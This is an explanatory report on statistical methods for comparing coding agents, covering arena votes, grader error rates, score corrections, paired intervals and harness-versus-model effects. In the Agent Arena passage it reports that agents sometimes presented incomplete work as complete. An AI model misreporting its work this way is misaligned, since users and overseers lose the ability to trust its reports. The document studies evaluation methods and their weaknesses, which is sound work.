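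Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee good code either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality. Some agents' fixes seemed to introduce more problems than others', but the differences largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of the changes.

### Blind votes from users

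Careful reviews by maintainers are expensive, and METR's study had only four reviewers. Voting sites, often called arenas, collect far more judgements by asking users to judge work they requested themselves. A user enters a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better result. The site then gives each model a strength β that best explains all the votes. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that model i beats model j is:

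p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The sites differ in what they ask people to judge. *Copilot Arena* (2025) showed developers two completions inside their code editor. Its ranking differed from those of standard benchmarks, on which smaller models tended to do better. *BigCodeArena* (2025) let users run the programs before voting. It collected about 14,000 conversations but dropped those with fewer than two turns or in which nobody ran the code, leaving 4,731 votes for ranking ten models. SWE-Agent-Arena comes closest to comparing whole policies, because two anonymous command-line agents work on the same task in identical environments.

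Code Arena, in which models build web applications, is much larger. LMArena, now called Arena, introduced it in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. According to Arena (2026), the site had 218,358 votes on 165 models by 4 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra led with a rating of 1,854, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 1,836, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,772. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-6.2 Astra would win about 53% of votes against GPT-6.2 Sol and 62% against Claude Opus 5.5.

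Hiding the models' names doesn't remove every bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into blind comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users' votes in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. The second bias may arise because people like a familiar style, or because the new answer fits better with the earlier ones. Arena corrected for both biases in its text, vision, search and document rankings, but it didn't list Code Arena among them or publish the size of either effect.

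### What voters reward

Voters in Code Arena judge a working website, and they probably read little of its code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu et al., 2026) analysed 6,858 Code Arena comparisons from July 2026. The median website had 1,540 lines of code, and the median user voted 188 seconds after the models finished. The sample excluded ties, websites that didn't build, and votes that took less than one minute or more than ten.

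Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted the user's vote 65.6% of the time when it had only the code, and 69.1% when it also had a recording of an agent using each website. A small model trained on earlier votes reached 69.7% with the code alone and 69.0% with the recordings alone. The recordings, which showed what a user could see and do, therefore predicted the vote about as well as the code did.

First impressions seem to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on games, a model predicted 64.4% of votes from only the opening frame of each recording and 69.3% from all 26 frames, compared with 50% for guessing. But a better model might learn more from the later frames. Only one person votes on each pair, so the data don't show how often a second user would agree, and it is unclear how much the predictions could improve.

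Mittal and colleagues give an example of model graders undervaluing the clarity that developers reward. A function had to compare each day's stock price with those of previous days. One completion stated the first day's answer explicitly, while the other computed it in the general loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight graders that gave consistent verdicts preferred the other.

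Blind votes can't replace specification-based tests, because users may prefer a website that looks better but works less well. An export button that loses data might not reduce a model's votes if no user presses it before voting. An evaluator who needs to know whether the button works should test it, and use blind votes to find out which of two working websites people prefer.

Arena also has a ranking, Agent Arena, that accounts for longer collaboration, which METR's single attempts left out. Arena (2026) assigns models to users' tasks at random and records signals such as whether the user marks the work as successful, praises it or complains, and accepts the agent's corrections. These signals need careful design. Until September 2026, the score for responding to corrections gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. Arena also found that agents sometimes presented incomplete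 work as complete, and a user who doesn't notice may mark it as a success.

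## Computing a comparison from imperfect grades

Some grades will be wrong however carefully an evaluator grades two policies, and a different set of tasks would have produced somewhat different scores. Either problem can create a false gap between the policies' scores or hide a real difference. The evaluator can correct for wrong grades after measuring how often they occur, and calculate how large a gap might arise by chance.

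### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the share of a policy's submissions that are correct, a the grader's false-accept rate and b its false-reject rate. The grader passes a correct submission with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the pass rate it reports is:

observed = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose policy A solves 60% of tasks and policy B solves 50%. For both, a is 8% and b is 24%, close to Datacurve's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro. The observed rates are:

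- A: 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 48.8%
- B: 0.50 × 0.76 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 42.0%

A still leads, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.8. When both policies face the same error rates, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.68 here. Both scores are also too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader overstates a policy's pass rate p when p is below a/(a + b), which is 25% here, and understates it when p is above.

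Now suppose B's code tends to resemble the reference solutions, with the same function names and error messages. Overspecified tests would then rarely reject B's correct work. If B's false-reject rate is 5%, its score becomes:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 51.5%

B now leads by 2.7 points, although it solves fewer tasks. The order reverses as soon as B's false-reject rate falls below about 10%.

### Correcting the score

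Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on medical screening:

p = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b)

For A, this gives (0.488 − 0.08) / 0.68 = 60%. For B, with its own false-reject rate of 5%, it gives (0.515 − 0.08) / 0.87 = 50%, which correctly puts A ahead of B again.

The correction removes B's false lead only because it uses separate error rates for each policy. If the evaluator had applied A's rates to both, B's corrected score would have been 64%, and its false lead would have grown from 2.7 points to 4.

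*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a model grader scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, for which 1 − a − b was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

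The correction divides by 1 − a − b, so the smaller that number is, the more it magnifies errors in the observed rate. An error of 3 points becomes 4.4 points when 1 − a − b is 0.68, and 30 points when it is 0.1. At zero, the grader passes correct and wrong submissions equally often, so its grades contain no information about p. The formula can also give impossible rates. If a policy's observed rate is 5% and a is 8%, the corrected rate is about −4%, which means the estimate of a is too high or the sample was unlucky.

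### Measuring each policy's error rates

To estimate a and b, the evaluator can draw submissions at random from each policy and have experts judge them without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include submissions the grader failed, because checking only the passes can't reveal false rejects.

Finding a large difference in error rates doesn't take many checks. With 60 correct submissions from each policy, the margin of error on the difference between false-reject rates of 24% and 5% is about 12 points, well below the 19-point difference. Ruling out a low error rate takes more checks. Ding and colleagues tested 59 patches without finding a false reject, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.95% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). They would have needed 99 patches without a false reject to rule out a rate of 3%.

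Pooling the two policies' error rates can mislead even when their difference isn't statistically significant. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the difference in grader quality between the two models was not significant, and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Pooling nevertheless produced a confident but false gap of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the grader.

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because a and b are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where o is the observed pass rate over n submissions, and the experts have checked m₁ correct submissions and m₀ wrong ones:

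variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Suppose experts check 100 of policy A's submissions and find 60 correct and 40 wrong. Even with an unlimited number of the grader's grades, which makes the first term vanish, the margin of error on A's corrected score is 10.7 points. If the evaluator ignored the grader and reported that 60 of the 100 were correct, the margin would be 9.6 points, so using the grader makes the estimate less precise.

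Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If the grader's two error rates are equal, the correction can beat using the experts' verdicts alone only when both rates are below about 15%, even with unlimited model grades. None of the seven model graders they tested on chat comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Combining many cheap grades with a few trusted ones

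A better method starts from the experts' verdicts and uses the cheap grades only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. One version, called PPI++, estimates p as:

p = expert pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other submissions − grader's pass rate on the checked ones)

Suppose experts judge 62 of A's 100 checked submissions correct. The grader passed 52% of those 100 but only 48.8% of a much larger unchecked set, so the checked submissions were probably slightly better than the rest. λ sets how much of that difference to apply to the experts' figure. Its best value here is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.62 + 0.65 × (0.488 − 0.52) = 0.60.

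The margin of error is now about 7.2 points. Without the grader, it would take roughly 180 expert checks to get a margin that small. A poor grader does little harm, because the best λ is then close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' verdicts. Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

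PPI++ can still misjudge the size of a lead. On Fiedler's biology questions, it put the right model ahead but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues also point out that methods like PPI++ need the checked submissions to have the same share of correct work as the rest. The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't require this, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. An evaluator who uses PPI++ should therefore draw the checked sample at random from the same run.

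### Pairing the results by task

Even perfect grades leave the question of chance. Suppose A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 82 | 30 | 112 |
| A fails | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A passes 56% and B passes 50%. The 152 tasks on which they agree cancel out, so the gap comes entirely from the other 48 and is (30 − 18)/200, or 6 points. Its standard error is:

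√(30 + 18 − (30 − 18)²/200) / 200 = 3.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the data are compatible with a slight advantage for B. An exact test gives a similar answer. If each of the 48 tasks were equally likely to go to either policy, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time.

Treating the two pass rates as if they came from different tasks would give a margin of about 9.8 points instead of 6.7. Pairing the results by task narrows the margin because the policies tend to pass and fail the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra trials.

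Readers of a leaderboard often have only the two pass rates, but they can still estimate the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, it is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now a policy's pass rate. In the example, this gives 3.5 points, and the exact value is 3.4. For two policies that each solve about half of 500 tasks, it gives 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

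The evaluator can also use this calculation to estimate how many tasks a comparison needs. If A's true lead were 6 points and the policies disagreed as often as they do here, about 515 tasks would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

Correcting for grading errors doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If a is 8% and b is 24% for both policies, dividing by 0.68 turns the 6-point gap into 8.8 points, but the interval also widens, to between −1.1 and 18.7 points. Uncertainty about a and b would widen it further.

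### Repeating the trials

Some of the randomness in scores comes from the agents themselves. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the temperature to zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly.

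In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different parts of the code, and only one solved the task.

With the typical variation in these experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for the randomness between runs, so enough runs will show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better on other tasks of the same kind.

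To account for both, an evaluator can split the variance of the gap into a part T, due to the choice of tasks, and a part R, due to randomness between runs. With K trials per policy on each of n tasks:

variance of the gap = (T + R/K) / n

In the 200-task example, T + R is about 0.236. *WatchPoint* (2026) suggests a plausible value for R. In two equivalent runs of the same model at temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail. If A and B are equally variable, R is about 0.115 and T about 0.121. More trials would then narrow the interval as follows:

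| Trials per policy on each task | Margin around the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.7 points |
| 2 | ±5.9 points |
| 4 | ±5.4 points |
| Unlimited | ±4.8 points |

A second trial reduces the margin more than the third and fourth combined, but only adding tasks can bring it below 4.8 points. Repeated trials may help more in other comparisons, since Wang found that R usually exceeds T when two models answer the same questions.

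The evaluator should average each policy's trials on a task before comparing the policies, because three trials of one task aren't three independent tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led by an average of 0.054 on a family of five tasks. Its lead on one task was 0.300, enough to account for the entire average lead. The author ran the tasks three more times with each configuration, but still treated the results as five paired observations instead of fifteen.

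It also matters whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% in at least one of five attempts, and 49.1% in all five.

### Tasks from the same repository

The intervals so far treat every task as independent, but Epoch AI notes that all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories. Familiarity with Django may help a model on every Django task, so those tasks provide less evidence than the same number from separate projects.

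Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error from groups of related tasks. Let dᵢ be A's score minus B's on task i, and d̄ the average difference. For each repository, the evaluator adds up dᵢ − d̄ over its tasks and squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of tasks:

standard error = √(Σ (repository total)²) / n

Suppose the 200 tasks come from ten repositories with 20 tasks each, and A's wins minus B's wins in each repository are 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3. These differences add up to 12, as before, so the gap is still 6 points. But the standard error rises from 3.4 to 4.5 points, and the interval widens to between −2.9 and 14.9. With only ten repositories, even this interval is probably a little too narrow.

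Miller found larger effects on two language benchmarks. Grouping related questions nearly doubled the standard error on one and tripled it on the other, but made little difference on a third benchmark.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter for code. Lewis ran one model with two configurations of the same harness on 169 tasks. One configuration solved 34 tasks that the other failed, and failed 5 that the other solved, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 when the unit is the task. When the unit is the repository, the better configuration won in six repositories and tied in five, and the p-value was 0.0625 after an adjustment for testing several results.

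The effect could still be real. The repository test counts only who won in each repository, not by how much, so with six wins and no losses it could hardly have given a stronger result. When Lewis instead resampled whole repositories, the interval for the improvement ran from 9.6 to 20.1 points.

Resampling can also combine the uncertainty about tasks with the uncertainty about grading errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of peer review, where the groups are papers. For two coding agents, the steps would be:

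1. Draw as many repositories as there are in the original set, at random and with replacement, and keep A's and B's results on each task together.
2. Draw new values of a and b for each policy, varying them as much as the size of the expert-checked sample implies.
3. Correct each policy's pass rate with its own error rates, and subtract B's from A's.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

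### Separating the harness from the model

A gap between two policies doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused it. To find out, the evaluator has to change one and keep the other fixed. Arjmandi did this with two models on 80 tasks. Each model ran in its own company's harness and in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies:

| Model | Own company's harness | deepagents |
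|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

When each model runs in its own company's harness, the comparison is between whole policies, and GPT-5.5 leads by 6.8 points. When both run in deepagents, it leads by 4.4 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so neither lead is secure.

The rows show the effect of the harness. Opus did 1.25 points worse in its own company's harness, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5, and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Pairing narrowed these intervals, but they are still about 17 and 11 points wide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the harnesses are equally good, since either could be several points better.

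The small average difference for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. Opus scored 9.0 points worse in its own company's harness on the 61 repository tasks, but 23.7 points better on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and treats it as a hypothesis for a new experiment. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

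Arjmandi's choice of tasks also limits what the averages can show. The 80 tasks came from a set of 256 and included all 24 on which the two companies' own pairings of model and harness had disagreed in a first run. These 24 made up 9% of the full set but 30% of the final one. Such tasks may be more informative about differences, but the averages no longer describe the full set. An evaluator who selects tasks this way could give the over-represented ones less weight.

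Lewis's results show that a harness's effect can depend on the model and its context window (the amount of text the model can read at once). The better configuration shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent got stuck. It solved 17.2 percentage points more of the tasks with a window of about 20,000 tokens, 6.5 points more with 43,000, and 0.6 points fewer with 262,000. With the smallest window, it raised the number of tasks Devstral solved from 22 to 53, but Nemotron's only from 16 to 25.

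Lewis therefore recommends comparing whole policies. Running every model in one shared harness is still useful for comparing models, but the result applies only to that harness and its settings, because a different harness might suit the losing model better.

### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the evaluator produced it. A report should state:

- **Policies:** the exact model, harness and settings, including the context window and time limit.
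- **Specification:** everything the agents received, whether they could ask questions, and any changes to the original task descriptions.
- **Test source:** who wrote the tests and from what, how the evaluator checked them against the specification, and whether anyone changed them after seeing submissions.
- **Grader:** for a model grader, its version and full instructions, whether it could run code, and how the evaluator combined repeated verdicts. For human graders, their experience with the project.
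- **Blinding:** what the graders could not see, and how often they guessed the policy correctly.
- **Exclusions:** how many trials the evaluator dropped for each policy, under what rule, and when they set the rule. In Arjmandi's experiment, counting three test runs that timed out as failures instead of leaving them out halved the GPT-5.5 difference, from 1.25 points to 0.6.
- **Error rates:** the false-accept and false-reject rates for each policy, the number of submissions behind them, and the scores before and after correction.
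- **Interval:** the paired gap with its 95% interval, the numbers of tasks, repositories and trials, and whether the interval allows for uncertainty in the error rates. The report should also mark any analysis that the evaluator chose after seeing the results.

When a grader's error rates are high or differ between policies, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. In the 200-task example, the evaluator could report that A's pass rate on these tasks was 6 points higher, but not that A is the better policy.
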